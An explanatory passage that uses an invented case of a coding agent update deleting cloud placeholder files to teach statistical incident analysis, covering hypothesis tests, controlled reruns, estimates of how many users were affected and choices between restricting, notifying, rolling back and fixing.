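In this invented example, a company updates its coding agent, and over the next month users report 18 cases of deleted files in 30 million sessions. The month before, users of the old version reported six cases in the same number of sessions.

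The developer first writes a case definition, which requires that the agent deleted a file that existed before the session began and that nothing in the conversation called for the deletion. Staff apply the definition to the reports about both versions and look for duplicates. Suppose all 24 reports meet the definition and none are duplicates.

If the update made no difference, each report would be equally likely to concern either version. The chance that at least 18 of the 24 concern the new one is

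$$\sum_{k=18}^{24} \binom{24}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{24} \approx 0.011.$$

A result of 1.1% would be fairly strong evidence if this developer monitored only deleted files, but it screens 50 types of failure. If the update had changed none of them, the chance of at least one result this extreme would be about 43%. The 1.1% figure also depends on assumptions that often fail for AI agents.

| Assumption | Chance of at least 18 of the 24 reports |
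|---|---|
| Equal exposure and independent failures | 1.1% |
| The new version handles twice as many files per session | 26% |
| Failures spread between agents, so every three reports have one origin | 14% |

The count is a good reason to spend a day investigating and a poor reason to withdraw the update.

The developer then looks for conditions that the reports share. In 14 of the 18, the user's project was in a cloud folder with a setting that keeps some files online only. In the logs, the setting appears in one session in 10,000, or about 3,000 of the 30 million. So there was one report for every 214 sessions with the setting, and one for every 7.5 million without it. The first rate is about 35,000 times the second. Staff may have looked through hundreds of settings before they found this one, and people who use it may complain more than others, but neither could plausibly explain a gap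 that large.

The four remaining reports are also fewer than the old version's six. If none of those six involved the setting, there is no sign that the update made deletions more common in other sessions. The whole increase is in the roughly one in 10,000 sessions that use the setting, so it would be hard to detect from the overall failure rate.

The setting might still only be correlated with the real cause, such as unusually large projects. Engineers therefore run the new version in disposable copies of similar projects, changing only the setting. The new version deletes files in 12 of 200 runs with the setting on and in none of 200 with it off. If the setting made no difference, all 12 failures would occur in the runs with it on in about one of 5,000 such experiments. If the old version also has no failures in 200 runs with the setting on, the update introduced the fault.

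In the logs of the 12 failed runs, the engineers notice that files stored online appear in the folder as empty placeholders, which the new version sometimes removes as clutter. If this explains the failures, other cloud services that use placeholders should cause the same failure, and folders with every file stored on the computer should not. If tests confirm this, the case definition should cover placeholders from any service, since a repair for one service would not prevent the failure with the others.

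The reruns also give an estimate of how many people lost files:

$$3{,}000 \times \frac{12}{200} = 180.$$

These sessions produced 14 reports, so about 8% of the failures led to a report. The 95% interval for 12 failures in 200 runs is about 3% to 10%, which puts the number of failures between roughly 90 and 310 and the reporting rate between 5% and 15%. The estimated number of failures could be too high because the engineers modelled their test projects on cases that had failed. Searching the logs of all 3,000 sessions for deletion commands would give a better count, if the company's privacy rules allow it.

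Mui and colleagues suggest recording such a case in four parts: the trigger, the mechanism, the effect on the user and the corrective action. Here these would be the online-only setting, the removal of placeholders, the lost files and whatever the developer decides to do. The record also gives each corrective action an owner and a follow-up plan, and lists missing logs as a weakness to correct. There is only weak evidence that reviewers would fill in the form consistently. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but these covered only five cases, and both reviewers helped write the paper.

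### Choosing what to do

The developer has several options, which need different amounts of evidence because a mistake costs more with some than with others.

| Choice | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Keep watching | The excess could be chance, and the harm is small or reversible |
| Restrict | Most failures share a condition that the developer can switch off or avoid |
| Notify | The developer can identify people who may have lost something and can still act |
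| Roll back | The old version does better in the same tests, and bringing it back won't revive worse faults |
| Fix | Engineers know the cause, and the failure disappears when they remove it |

The developer can restrict the agent as soon as it sees that 14 of the 18 reports share a setting, before any reruns. It could require users to confirm deletions in folders with online-only files. This would inconvenience users in one session in 10,000, and the developer could reverse it within hours if the setting turned out to be irrelevant. At 180 failures a month, about six more people lose files each day the developer waits. The developer can also use the restriction as a test. If it had no effect, about seven reports should come from the next two weeks of these sessions, and the chance of none would be about 0.1%. Some users report late, so the developer should allow time before counting.

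Notification is also urgent because cloud services often keep deleted files for only a limited time. About 166 of the 180 people affected haven't complained, and some may not know that anything is missing. The developer could write to everyone behind the 3,000 sessions and explain how to check for missing files and restore them. About 94% of recipients would have lost nothing, but an unnecessary message does little harm. The messages would also prompt more complaints, so the developer should afterwards measure the failure rate from logs instead of reports.

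Rolling back the update would change all 30 million sessions to protect the 3,000. That would make sense if the fault could appear anywhere, or if the developer had no way to restrict the agent. Here the restriction protects the same sessions with much less disruption, and a rollback might bring back other faults that the update repaired.

Confirming a fix takes the most evidence. Another 200 runs without a failure would show that the fix had helped, but the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%, or 45 deletions a month. About 3,000 clean runs would lower that limit to three a month. Until then, the developer can leave the confirmation step in place.

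The remaining four reports, without the setting, only need monitoring. The developer can agree in advance to reopen the case if a month of similar traffic brings 12 or more such reports. If six a month is normal, that would happen by chance in about 2% of months. Someone has to be responsible for making that decision on a set date, or nobody will monitor the reports, as happened with the Cobalt crashes after 2008.
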